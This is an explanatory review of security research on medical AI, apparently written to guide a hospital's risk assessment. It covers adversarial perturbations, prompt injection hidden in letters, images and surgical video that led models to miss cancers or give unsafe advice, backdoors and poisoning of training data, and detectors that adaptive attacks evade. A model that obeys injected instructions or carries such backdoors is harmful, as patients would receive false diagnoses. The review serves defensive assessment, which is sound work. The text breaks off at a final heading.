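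The researchers tried three kinds of false outline. One was empty, with the whole brain labeled as background, another assigned random pixels to a wrong structure, and the third enlarged a single structure while leaving the others intact. The enlargement lowered the average Dice score least, with the DenseNet still reaching between 0.79 and 0.82, compared with as little as 0.42 for the empty outline. But an error that lowers the score only slightly can be more dangerous, because a slightly enlarged structure looks plausible, while anyone planning a treatment would notice an empty outline immediately.

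Dong and colleagues list far fewer studies of segmentation than of classification. In one of them, Cui and colleagues misled segmentation models by changing about 1% of the pixels, without access to the models' internals. In another, Bortsova and colleagues made a chest X-ray model draw a heart symbol instead of the anatomy. They built that attack on a surrogate model trained on entirely different images, but it needed a high level of noise to transfer to the target model.

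An attack can also begin before the image exists. An MRI scanner records raw signals, which a model may then reconstruct into an image. Dong and colleagues describe a study in which adding perturbations to the raw signals disturbed the reconstruction, as did slightly rotating the patient's position during the scan.

### Are medical models easier to fool?

Ma and colleagues concluded that attacks on medical images need smaller perturbations than attacks on everyday photographs. Their PGD attacks on medical images almost always succeeded at 1/255, while the figure they gave for photographs was more than 8/255. However, they took the photograph figure from an earlier study of targeted attacks, and their own attacks were untargeted. It is harder to get a photograph misclassified as one chosen class out of a thousand than to get an X-ray misclassified as the only other class, so some of the apparent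 eightfold gap comes from comparing different tasks.

A more direct comparison by Yao and colleagues gives the claim some support. They attacked the same network design with the same budget on retinal images, chest X-rays and two collections of everyday images, trying to change the model's internal features (the intermediate values it computes on the way to its answer) as much as possible. The features changed more on the medical images, but the test did not count wrong diagnoses.

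Results for the medical tasks vary widely. Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran PGD on the same three kinds of image as Ma and colleagues, also with ResNet-50. At a budget of 0.01, his skin model fell from 90.5% accuracy to 0%, while his retinal model lost only about 3%. His model for collapsed lungs was still 80.5% accurate at 0.32, a budget that lets every pixel change by almost a third of the brightness range.

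The last figure is hard to reconcile with the 0% that Ma and colleagues measured at 0.004 on X-rays from the same public collection. PGD may have missed perturbations that would have fooled the model, though Wasserman did not test this. The network's design also mattered. When Wasserman used a different one, his collapsed-lung model remained usable only up to a budget of 0.005. B's staff should therefore not assume that a result for one chest X-ray model applies to another, even when both detect the same condition.

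Ma and colleagues propose two causes for the weakness of medical models. The first is the texture of medical images, which often have fine biological detail all over. This makes the model's output sensitive to pixels in a large part of the image, including areas unrelated to the disease. They concede that this is only a partial answer, because photographs can be highly textured too.

Ma and colleagues give more weight to the second cause, which is that developers use networks designed for a thousand kinds of object on much simpler medical tasks. Such a network has more capacity than it needs, and its loss can rise steeply around each image. When they plotted the loss around several examples, it rose much more steeply for medical images than for photographs. But they used the same network design throughout, so they did not test whether a smaller one would resist attacks better. The skin results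 of Paschali and colleagues suggest it might not, since their most compact network, MobileNet, lost the most accuracy. That was a black-box test on a different dataset, though, so it does not answer the question either.

Attacks also seem to succeed more often when a model has more classes to choose from. FGSM perturbations of only 0.3/255 reduced accuracy to 16% in a two-class chest X-ray model, 10% in a three-class model and 3% in a four-class model. Similarly, Li and colleagues found lower success rates when they reduced their tasks to two classes.

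### Are the attacks easier to detect?

The other half of the claim is that a detector can easily spot attacked medical images. Ma and colleagues trained simple detectors on the internal features of their models. The best ones distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUC above 0.99 for every attack and all three kinds of image. On photographs, similar detectors often score below 0.80.

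Yao and colleagues worked out why the features give the attack away. In a model with two answers, the gradient for each feature in the last layer before the output is

(1 − p) × (w₀ − w₁)

Here p is the probability of the wrong answer that the attacker wants, and w₀ and w₁ are the fixed weights that connect the feature to the correct and the wrong answer. The first factor is always positive and the second never changes, so every step of the attack pushes the feature in the same direction. After many steps, the features lie far outside the range of ordinary images. The features of medical images move more easily than those of photographs, so they end up further out.

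Adversarial images are easy to detect only when the attacker doesn't try to evade detection. Yao and colleagues built an attack that fools the diagnostic model while keeping the image's features close to their normal range, and most detectors' AUC fell from near 1 to below 0.80. The attacker knew the diagnostic model but not which detector was in use, so keeping the detector secret would not have helped.

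They also tried attacks designed to defeat a single detector. One detector measures how common an image's features are. On chest X-rays, an attack aimed at it lowered its AUC to 0.58, while a neural network detector still scored 0.96 against the same attack. Combining detectors may therefore help against an attacker who has prepared for only one of them, but the broader attack weakened them all.

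A detector also rejects some clean images, and Yao and colleagues set theirs to reject 10% of them. At that setting, the best of six detectors caught about half of the chest X-rays altered by the team's modified version of PGD, and the other five caught fewer than 2%. If hospital B handled as many X-rays as the Mayo trial, about 22,900 in five months, its staff would face some 2,300 false alarms over that period, and the detector would still miss about half of these attacks or more.

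## Assessing attacks on heart tracings, patient records and language models

A single number can serve as the perturbation budget for an X-ray because every pixel measures brightness on the same scale, and nobody notices a slight change to any of them. Other clinical inputs don't work this way. An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a line, and a cardiologist can see even a tiny square step that no heart would produce. A patient record mixes blood pressures, temperatures and laboratory results, each with its own range of possible values. A diagnosis code is either present or absent, so it cannot change slightly. Adding one "no" to a letter can reverse its meaning. A study of attacks on any of these inputs has to state what the attacker may change and what would reveal the attack.

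### Smooth changes to a heart tracing

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a model that reads single-lead ECGs, the kind a smartwatch records. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. The model was a 13-layer network that had won a 2017 competition. It sorted recordings of about 9 to 60 seconds into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke), another rhythm, or noise. The researchers held out a tenth of their 8,528 recordings for testing, and the model classified 88% of those correctly.

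Ordinary PGD left square steps in the tracings. To avoid them, the researchers built smoothness into the attack:

x̂ = x + average of (θ ∗ K₁), …, (θ ∗ K₅)

Here θ is a raw perturbation, and each K is a bell-shaped set of weights. The operation ∗ replaces each value of θ with a weighted average of itself and its neighbors, over windows of 5 to 19 time steps. PGD adjusts θ rather than the tracing itself, so it searches for the raw perturbation that most increases the model's error after smoothing. Smoothing the perturbation only after PGD had finished could remove the details that fool the model.

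The white-box attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test tracings that the model had classified correctly, which would leave a robust accuracy of roughly 23%. For tracings showing atrial fibrillation, the attack was targeted, because the researchers wanted the model to classify them as normal.

Two specialists compared 250 altered tracings with their originals, and on average judged 98.6% of the pairs to show the same diagnosis. The preprint also gives 98.6% for a different quantity, the share of altered signals that the model misdiagnosed. The better figure for the attack's success is 74%. In another test, the specialists had to pick out the altered tracing in each of 100 pairs. They found 95% of those made with ordinary PGD but only 62% of the smoothed ones, where guessing would give 50%.

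*ECGadv* (2019) supports using smoothness as the limit on an attack's changes. Most people who compared altered tracings found a change harder to see when the attack limited the change's roughness rather than its overall size.

The attack's success did not depend on exact values. When Han and colleagues added random noise to the perturbations and smoothed them again, the attack still worked on 87.6% of the tracings where it had originally succeeded. But they added this noise to a file, and *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) notes that earlier ECG attacks were software simulations and that noise makes it difficult to inject a perturbation through a sensor. *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reports that Han and colleagues also thought a hacker would struggle to repeat the attack on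 data from a real device. The 74% therefore applies to an intruder who can edit recordings and has a copy of the model, and is weak evidence of what someone standing next to the patient could do.

### Laboratory values and diagnosis codes

In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. They trained it on 37,559 records from intensive care units at one Boston hospital. Each record was a table of 19 measurements (6 vital signs and 13 laboratory results) over 48 hours, with every value rescaled to between 0 and 1. The model's AUC was 0.91.

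A perturbation spread thinly over the whole table would be small everywhere, but it could also alter the pattern of the patient's illness. The researchers therefore made the attack pay for its changes:

minimize (score of the original prediction − score of the wrong one) + λ × (sum of all changes)

Further changes don't improve the first term once the prediction flips. The penalty λ favors leaving most entries unchanged, and a higher penalty gives fewer but larger changes.

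For more than half of the patients correctly predicted to survive, changing about 3% of the entries, none by more than 0.15, was enough to make the model predict death. Each table has 19 × 48 = 912 entries, so 3% is about 27. The attack tended to change recent values, and sodium and carbon dioxide pressure were the most sensitive measurements. Making a dying patient look likely to survive was harder.

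Sun and colleagues did not strictly limit the changes to plausible ones, and some laboratory values constrain each other. A patient with a carbon dioxide pressure of 40 mmHg and a bicarbonate of 24 mmol/L has a blood pH of about 7.40. If the pressure rises to 50 and the bicarbonate stays the same, the pH should fall to about 7.30. All three measurements are in the table, so an attack that raised only the carbon dioxide pressure would produce an inconsistent record, which a doctor or a simple software check could notice.

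The 3% is also a share of the prepared table, not of the patient record. Hospitals rarely measure sodium every hour, so the researchers filled gaps with each patient's average. An intruder in the record system could change only the real results, and each change would also shift the filled-in values. Sun and colleagues wanted to show clinicians which measurements need the most care because a small error could change the prediction, not to assess security. They describe no attacker, so hospital B could use their result as a list of sensitive values but not as an estimate of risk.

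They did not attack diagnosis codes. Even a limit of two codes added or removed can be too loose, because two codes can make the record describe a sicker patient. Sun and colleagues give the example of adding high blood pressure and heart failure to the record of a patient who has neither. A model that then raises its estimate of risk has responded correctly to a false record.

### Instructions hidden in letters, documents and images

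A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and any attached document as one stream of text. Because it is trained to follow instructions, it may follow any that appear in the document. Prompt injection exploits this weakness, and *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes two forms. In a direct injection, the user types the instruction, for example a demand for the names of all patients with HIV. In an indirect injection, someone else plants it in material the model will read later.

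Suppose hospital B also uses a language model to summarize incoming referral letters. A letter could contain an instruction to leave out a drug allergy, written in white type on a white page. The doctor would not see the instruction, but the model would, because it reads the text stored in the file. If the model looks up guidelines before it answers, anyone who can edit a guideline page can plant an instruction there, and it will affect every patient whose question brings up that page. If the model reads images, the instruction can be hidden in the dark margin of a scan.

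B's staff would have to redo their table of attackers for such a tool. In the table for the X-ray tool, the outsider on the internet could change nothing. But anyone can send a hospital a letter, and hiding a sentence in it requires no surrogate model or knowledge of gradients.

An attacker may not need to plant an instruction, because models also repeat false facts. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a test in which researchers added one invented disease, symptom or test to each fictional case. The models often explained the invented term confidently, but a one-line warning in the prompt sharply reduced this. Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026) reports a larger Mount Sinai study, with nine models and more than a million prompts, which found that models can pass on false claims placed in realistic hospital notes. A false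 fact can also mislead a human reader, and it has the same effect whether someone planted it or mistyped it. Prompt injection studies instead measure whether a model follows an instruction in text that it should only read.

### Cancer images with text added

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues tested general-purpose models that read both images and text. They used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, microscopy and skin photography. They asked the models to describe each image and added an instruction to name the organ but state that it looked healthy. The instruction appeared in the typed prompt, in the image itself, or in an image sent just before. When it appeared in an image, the text was large and clear, tiny, or almost the same shade as the background.

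The table shows how often each model missed the cancer. The last column gives the attack success rate, recalculated as the share of initially detected cancers that the injection hid, assuming that the injection never helped a model find a cancer.

| Model | Missed without injection | Missed with injection | Published success rate | Share of detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 35% | 70% | 33% | 54% |
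| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 17% | 57% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22% | 89% | 67% | 86% |
| Reka Core (May 2024) | 41% | 92% | 51% | 86% |

Clusmann and colleagues measure an attack's success by the rise in missed cancers, which makes a poor model look more resistant than it is. Reka Core missed 41% of the cancers even without the attack, so there were fewer left for the attack to hide. The attack made both Reka Core and GPT-4o miss about 86% of the cancers they had otherwise detected, yet Reka Core seems safer by the published rate.

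Hiding the text did not weaken the attack on GPT-4o or Reka Core. Low-contrast text misled the two Claude models less often than clear text did, and Claude 3 Opus missed 14% of the cancers with low-contrast text compared with 69% with clear text. The researchers then added a reminder to follow the highest ethical standards, which reduced successful injections against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28% but did not protect GPT-4o, Reka Core or Claude 3 Opus. A second copy of the model, told to search the image for malicious content, did not protect those three either.

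Every image showed a cancer, so the study cannot show how often an injection would produce a false alarm. The models also received single slices, whereas a radiologist scrolls through a whole scan. The researchers repeated each query three times, which measures how consistent a model is but does not add patients to the sample.

### Unsafe medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of conversations with and without prompt injection. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient, such as a pregnant woman with nausea, asks a chatbot for advice, and chose an unsafe recommendation for each. They ran every scenario three times with an injection and three times without on each of three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini (2024), Gemini 2.0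 Flash-Lite (2025) and Claude 3 Haiku (2024). Each conversation had six turns. The injection entered with the patient's third message, and the researchers checked the model's recommendation in the fourth turn.

Some injections used details of the patient's case to make the recommendation sound reasonable. For the most dangerous drugs, the researchers added forged evidence, such as an invented meta-analysis or guideline. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection (94%) and in 4 of 108 without one. The unsafe advice persisted to the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, in 75 of the 108 conversations with an injection. All six failed injections were against Claude 3 Haiku. In three of them, it refused to recommend that a pregnant woman take thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects.

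The abstract also reports 92% success (33 of 36 conversations) in the scenarios with extremely high harm. But the study lists five such scenarios with nine runs each, which makes 45 conversations. The counts for high and extremely high harm appear to have been swapped, which would make the correct figure 42 of 45, or 93%. The difference is trivial, but the overall success rate is safer to quote.

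In October 2025 the researchers repeated the thalidomide scenario with three larger models and a refined injection in the first message. The injection succeeded in five of five runs against GPT-5 (2025) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), and in four of five against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). Five successes in five runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 48%, and all the runs used one scenario. The results therefore show that the attack can work on these larger models, but they are too limited to rank the models by vulnerability.

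In both experiments, the researchers put the injection in the patient's own message, as a malicious browser extension might, rather than in a document. Someone who controls the browser could probably rewrite the chatbot's answer on the screen without manipulating the model. For hospital B's referral letters, where the attacker controls only the letter, the 94% is weak evidence at best. The model might follow an instruction in an attached letter less often than one in its user's message, and Lee and colleagues did not test this.

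### A medical model and newer general ones

Models trained for medicine might resist these attacks better than general ones. The conference abstract *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare* (Shiroshima and Takemoto, December 2025) compared Google's MedGemma (2025) with three general models. It tested prompt injection and adversarial perturbations built on public surrogate models.

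| Model | Success of prompt injection | Success of transferred perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma (2025) | 38% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 57% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 69% | 17% |

The evidence is thin for Shiroshima and Takemoto's suggestion that medical training helps against injection. They used 18 cases, three for each of six types of image, and the abstract doesn't define success or give a margin of error. If each rate came from 18 independent images, a result near 38% would be compatible with true rates from about 17% to 64%. The gap between MedGemma and Claude Sonnet 4 amounts to about two cases. The comparison also included only one medical model, so its training is just one of many possible explanations for the gap.

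The two columns show that one test cannot replace the other, since Claude Opus 4.1 came last against injection but second against perturbations. The 37% for MedGemma is for an attacker without access to the model. Google lets anyone download it, so an attacker could run a white-box attack, which succeeded more than 80% of the time. A hospital that installs a downloadable model has to assume that an attacker has a copy.

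Zhang, Qadir and colleagues moved the test to video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (July 2026). They gave four models 100 clips from operations and endoscopies, with tasks such as spotting a forgotten sponge, a polyp or bleeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) did best before the attack, but its accuracy fell from 80% to 45% when the false instruction was in the typed prompt and to 50% when text stayed on screen throughout the clip. OpenAI's o4-mini (2025) fell from 65% to 21% and 24% respectively. Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) and Qwen 2.5-VL (2025) lost even more accuracy when the text stayed on screen. Text that appeared only briefly at the start had less effect, but still reduced Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 39%.

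The researchers also tested the models on ten clips that showed bleeding and ten that did not. False text could make the models miss real bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. Qwen's accuracy on the clips without bleeding fell from 70% to 3%. Text disguised as ordinary device information was usually less effective, but it reduced o4-mini's accuracy as much as undisguised text did. Asking the models to reason step by step helped Qwen but made o4-mini worse, so a hospital cannot assume that a model that explains its reasoning is safer.

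The video study is recent, but its models are from 2024 and 2025. A hospital choosing a model in late 2026 will probably be offered a newer one, and these rates may not apply to it. The rates are still a reason to ask the supplier for an injection test on the exact version for sale.

### Does a second input protect the model?

A model that uses both an X-ray and text can still draw on one if an attacker alters the other, but the attacker also has two inputs to target. Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, tested both possibilities on chest X-rays from Indiana University. They trained one network on the images and another on the accompanying text to classify each patient's chest as normal or not, then combined the networks in three ways. Early fusion merges the two networks' internal features before any prediction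 is made. In late fusion, each network makes its own prediction, and a final layer learns how much weight to give each. An ensemble adds the two predictions.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who have the disease, on a scale where 100 is perfect. PGD changed the images within a perturbation budget of 0.03, and the text attack replaced words with supposed synonyms.

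| Attack | Early fusion | Late fusion | Ensemble | Attacked input alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 94 | 92 | – |
| PGD on the images | 91 | 92 | 15 | 0 |
| Synonyms in the text | 50 | 33 | 57 | 37 |
| Both | 13 | 31 | 1 | – |

Late fusion almost completely withstood the attack on the images, even though the image network alone scored 0. When the text was attacked, late fusion did worse than the text network alone. This is probably because the final layer had learned to rely on the text and largely ignore the image, which protects the model only from an attacker who cannot alter the text. The ensemble gave both inputs equal weight and failed when the image network gave wrong answers with high confidence.

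Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining inputs makes models more robust, but their text input was the radiologist's report, including its conclusions. A model given the phrase "no acute pulmonary disease" can find the answer with little use of the X-ray. Hospital B's triage tool runs before any report exists, so it could use at most the doctor's reason for ordering the scan. That text gives much less information about the diagnosis, and a model trained with it would probably depend more on the image.

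The synonym attack also breaks the rule that altered data must still look real. One altered report contains the phrase "Pleural infinite are unmortgaged", presumably in place of a statement that the pleural spaces were clear. A radiologist would notice this, so the low scores show how the model performs when nobody reads the text first. An attacker trying to avoid detection would have to make fewer or better substitutions.

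### Systems that can write to the record or place orders

The language models in these experiments only answered questions. Some newer systems, called agents, can also act, for example by searching a patient's record, choosing a test or carrying out several steps in a row. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) argue in their review, *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, that agents need limited permissions, a log of their actions, a way to recover from errors, and a point at which they hand over to a human.

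A successful injection can do more against an agent than against a chatbot. When a model only summarizes a letter, a clinician still has to read the summary and act on it, and may catch the error. If an agent can order a drug from the same letter, a sentence hidden in the letter may lead directly to an order. An agent that writes to the patient record can also leave a false entry that later models and doctors work from, long after anyone last looked at the letter.

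The success rates from Clusmann, Lee and Zhang can't be applied to agents, for which they could be too high or too low. An agent might refuse to prescribe a drug that a chatbot would recommend, or hospital software might block the order because it conflicts with the patient's allergies. But an agent reads far more material during a task than a chatbot does in one conversation, so an attacker has more places to hide an instruction. A useful study of an agent would count the actions it attempted, the ones that went through, and the ones that a confirmation step stopped. If hospital B were offered an agent supported only by a chatbot study, its staff could limit the damage by letting the agent read the record and draft orders, but not sign them.

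## Assessing attacks on training data and patient privacy

Poisoning alters the model before hospital B receives it, whereas perturbations and hidden instructions leave the model unchanged. The attacker may work for the manufacturer or for any hospital or contractor that supplied images or labels. Privacy attacks threaten the patients whose records were used to train the model.

### Wrong labels and hidden triggers

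The simplest way to poison a model is to corrupt its training labels. If someone marks 3,000 of a manufacturer's 10,000 collapsed-lung X-rays as clear, the triage tool trained on them will learn to miss some collapsed lungs. A test on correctly labeled X-rays should show lower sensitivity. But if the test images come from the same mislabeled collection, some of the collapsed lungs the tool misses will be scored as correct answers.

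A backdoor avoids this kind of exposure. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, compare it to two networks working side by side. One reads the image normally, while the other looks only for the trigger and overrides the first when it finds one. Poisoned training examples teach a single network to do both jobs. An ordinary accuracy test then measures

measured accuracy = (1 − t) × accuracy without the trigger + t × accuracy with it

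where t is the share of test images that carry the trigger. Suppose hospital B tests its tool on 2,000 X-rays, and the tool is right on 90% of ordinary images but wrong on every image with the trigger. If no test image carries the trigger, B measures 90%. If two do, it measures 89.9%. A larger test would not help, because the attacker decides where the trigger appears.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, demonstrated a backdoor attack on chest X-rays shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. He added a small white square to about 47 X-rays showing pneumonia, 1% of the 4,708 training images, and relabeled them as normal. The resulting models were 86.9% accurate on ordinary test images, compared with 86.6% for models trained on clean data. When he added the square to test images showing pneumonia, the models classified 98.9% of them as normal.

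Retraining a purchased model on local data may not remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues built one into a network that reads US traffic signs, then retrained the network on Swedish signs. Its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present.

Some poisoning attacks need no trigger because they make the model misclassify one chosen image, which the attacker does not alter. Their success can depend heavily on how the victim trains the model. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, repeated two such attacks on everyday images and measured success rates of 92% and 88%. When they added random flips and crops to the training images, a common practice, the rates fell to 51% and 19%. Tamang trained his models without such changes, so his 98.9% figure may also be lower for a commercial product.

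### A backdoor in clinical notes

In *BadCLM*, Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) put a backdoor into language models that predict from a patient's notes whether the patient will die in hospital. They trained the models on 14,068 hospital visits from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive care records, and tested them on 3,107. The trigger was a short string of letters with no medical meaning, such as "mn", inserted into the notes. The table compares four models. Attack success is the share of notes with the trigger for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

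| Model | AUC, clean model | AUC, backdoored model without trigger | Attack success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 88% |
| BioRoberta | 0.83 | 0.86 | 91% |
| BioBERT | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90% |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 91% |

Lyu and colleagues also tested ClinicalBERT with triggers meant to make dying patients look likely to survive and with triggers meant to do the reverse. Both succeeded 90.3% of the time, but the evidence is much weaker for the first kind. In that test, the backdoored model was 89.5% accurate without the trigger, which means about 326 errors in 3,107 visits. Only 359 of those visits ended in death. If nearly all the errors were missed deaths, the model could have predicted survival for about 91% of the dying patients without any trigger.

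The backdoor clearly worked in the other direction, making the model predict death for patients who survived. Without the trigger, the model made about 339 errors, so it wrongly predicted death for at most 12% of the 2,748 survivors. The trigger raised that to 90%.

Lyu and colleagues added false examples and also changed the training procedure so that parts of the model would concentrate on the trigger. Someone who trains or publishes a model could make that change, but a clerk who can only add notes to the record could not, so the 90% result is weak evidence of what the clerk could achieve.

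### False medical claims in training text

Developers of large language models collect much of their training text from the web, where anyone can publish. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) simulated an attack that exploits this by replacing 0.001% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to make harmful medical errors than models trained on the original, but scored as well on the standard medical benchmarks.

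This attack has no trigger, so the errors can appear whenever a user asks about the subject. A tester could find them by asking about that subject and checking the answers, but a high benchmark score gives little reassurance. Alber and colleagues also checked the models' output against a database of known medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply that about one in five warnings was a false alarm.

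### Where the figure of 100 to 500 samples comes from

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies. They conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care model, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. They add that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data, so a larger dataset gives no protection.

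The evidence is less medical than this summary suggests. The supporting table lists a clinical use for each type of model, such as radiology or documentation, but most of the experiments behind it used everyday images, general text or simulations. The table cites a later version of *BadNets*, a study of handwritten digits and traffic signs, for the networks common in medical imaging. It also cites a 2018 paper for vision transformers, a network design introduced in 2020.

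The strongest source for the claim about absolute numbers is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, the largest on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Into the training text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model a backdoor, which was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but it worked at every model size with 250, even though these made up only 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

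The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when Souly and colleagues trained an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B (2024), to refuse harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. However, they tested only simple behaviors and models with at most 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, and they did not test whether one would survive the safety training that commercial models receive.

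Adding clean data may do little to weaken the effect of a rare trigger, because almost no clean text contains the trigger. Accurate pages about a vaccine, however, work against a false claim about it. The result of Souly and colleagues therefore may not apply to the kind of misinformation that Alber and colleagues planted.

Abtahi and colleagues also cite two image studies for the claim that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their percentage, but neither study establishes it. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that a percentage is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. But when they enlarged the dataset and kept the poisoned share at 1%, they found no consistent trend in the attacks' success. If only the number mattered, the attacks should have grown stronger, because 1% of a larger dataset is more images. Abtahi and colleagues cite *BadNets* as showing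 that an attack needs about 200 to 400 poisoned images whether the network is trained on 10,000 images or a million, but the paper's digit and traffic-sign datasets are far smaller than a million images.

The claim is plausible but unproven for medical imaging. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned X-rays at 250 while increasing the number of clean ones from, say, 10,000 to a million. Tamang instead varied the poisoned share of a fixed-size dataset, so the number and the share rose together. His result does show that an attack can succeed with fewer than 100 poisoned X-rays, since about 47 were enough in his small dataset. If a manufacturer tells hospital B that its tool is safe because it was trained on a million images, B's staff have no evidence that a dataset of that size makes it safe.

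### Eight scenarios and their detection delays

Abtahi and colleagues combine this evidence with eight hypothetical scenarios. In one, an insider with access to a hospital's image archive adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to the million used to retrain a pneumonia model, and the model begins to miss the disease in one demographic group. In another, 200 to 500 recruits visit clinics with scripted symptoms, and transcription software enters the false histories into patient records that are later used to train other models.

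They rate their confidence as medium for five of the scenarios and low for three. They give none a high rating, which they reserve for scenarios that health care studies directly support.

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection would take anywhere from 3-6 months for a manipulated operating-room schedule to 3-5 years for an organ-allocation model. They explain in their methods that these estimates come from expert judgment, but their summary of findings presents delays of 6-12 months as an empirical result. To measure a delay, researchers would need poisoning attacks that hospitals had eventually discovered, and the scenarios describe none. Hospital B could use the scenarios to find rows missing from its table of attackers, but it should not rely on the estimated delays to decide how often to check the tool.

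### Poisoned updates in federated learning

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' data. A central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each one trains it on its own patients and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the model's internal numbers. The server combines the updates, usually as a weighted average:

new model = old model + (n₁/N) × update₁ + … + (n_K/N) × update_K

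Here n₁ is the number of patients at the first hospital, K is the number of hospitals, and N is the total number of patients. The server then sends out the new model, and the process repeats.

A dishonest participant can poison its own training data or edit the update it sends to the server. With 50 hospitals of equal size, each update has a weight of 2% in the average. A hospital could cancel the effect of averaging by sending an update 50 times as large, but the server could easily notice an update that large. A more careful attacker keeps every update within the normal range. Abtahi and colleagues cite work by Fang and colleagues in which such attacks defeated rules designed to limit the influence of dishonest participants.

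One such rule takes the median of the updates instead of the average, so that a single extreme value has little effect. It can also suppress legitimate updates. A children's hospital might send unusual updates because its patients are unusual, and the server has no access to the images that could explain the difference.

The clinical evidence is thin here too. Abtahi and colleagues describe another hypothetical scenario, in which one dishonest hospital makes a shared pathology model misclassify rare cancers at every hospital in the network. The experimental result they list for federated training, an attack success rate of at least 60% with 250 poisoned samples, comes from a simulation with language models. Hospital B should ask whether the manufacturer updates the triage tool through federated training. If so, every participating hospital belongs in B's table of attackers.

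### What backdoor detectors can find

Tamang mainly wanted to test whether two existing detectors work better together. Both examine the internal features that the trained model computes for each training image, one class at a time. The spectral method finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and gives a high score to images that lie far out along it. The clustering method splits the class into two groups and flags the smaller one if it makes up no more than 35% of the class. Without that limit, it would flag images in every clean class, because it always produces two groups. The combined score weights the two methods equally.

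The table shows averages over five training runs for the small chest X-rays and for CIFAR-10, a set of everyday images in ten classes.

| Training images | Share poisoned | Attack success | Spectral method, AUC | Poisoned images found by clustering | Combined score, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 0.99 | 99.6% | 1.00 |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 0.94 | 99.8% | 1.00 |
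| Chest X-rays | 10% | 100% | 0.89 | 99.5% | 1.00 |
| Everyday images | 1% | 91.7% | 0.93 | 91.6% | 0.97 |
| Everyday images | 5% | 96.5% | 0.81 | 96.0% | 0.96 |
| Everyday images | 10% | 97.2% | 0.55 | 0% | 0.55 |

In the last row the backdoor worked almost perfectly, but clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images. The 35% limit probably explains this. If q is the share of the data that belonged to the attacker's chosen class before the attack, and p is the share the attacker poisons and moves into it, then the poisoned part of that class is

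p / (q + p)

For the everyday images, this is 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%, which is above the limit. For the X-rays, about 26% of which were normal, it is only 28%. Tamang could not explain why the spectral method also failed.

The formula suggests that a rare class is easier to poison without detection. Suppose 10% of the X-rays behind hospital B's tool show a collapsed lung, and an attacker wants to cause false alarms by moving clear X-rays into that class. If clustering put the poisoned and clean images in separate groups, it would stop flagging the poisoned ones once they exceeded about 5.4% of the whole collection.

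The near-perfect X-ray results also come from an easy case, in which the trigger was a solid white square in the same place every time. Other researchers have built triggers for medical images that are designed to evade detectors, but Tamang did not test any. On clean everyday images, clustering flagged nothing in three of the five runs but wrongly flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the images in the other two. At a 3% rate, a collection of a million images would produce 30,000 false alarms.

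Hospital B can run these detectors itself only if it has the full training set and access to the model's internals. It can ask the manufacturer for the results, including what type of trigger was tested and what share of the data was poisoned. Without that access, B could watch for disagreement between the tool and other models. Abtahi and colleagues propose this method but have not tested it.

### Finding out whose records trained a model

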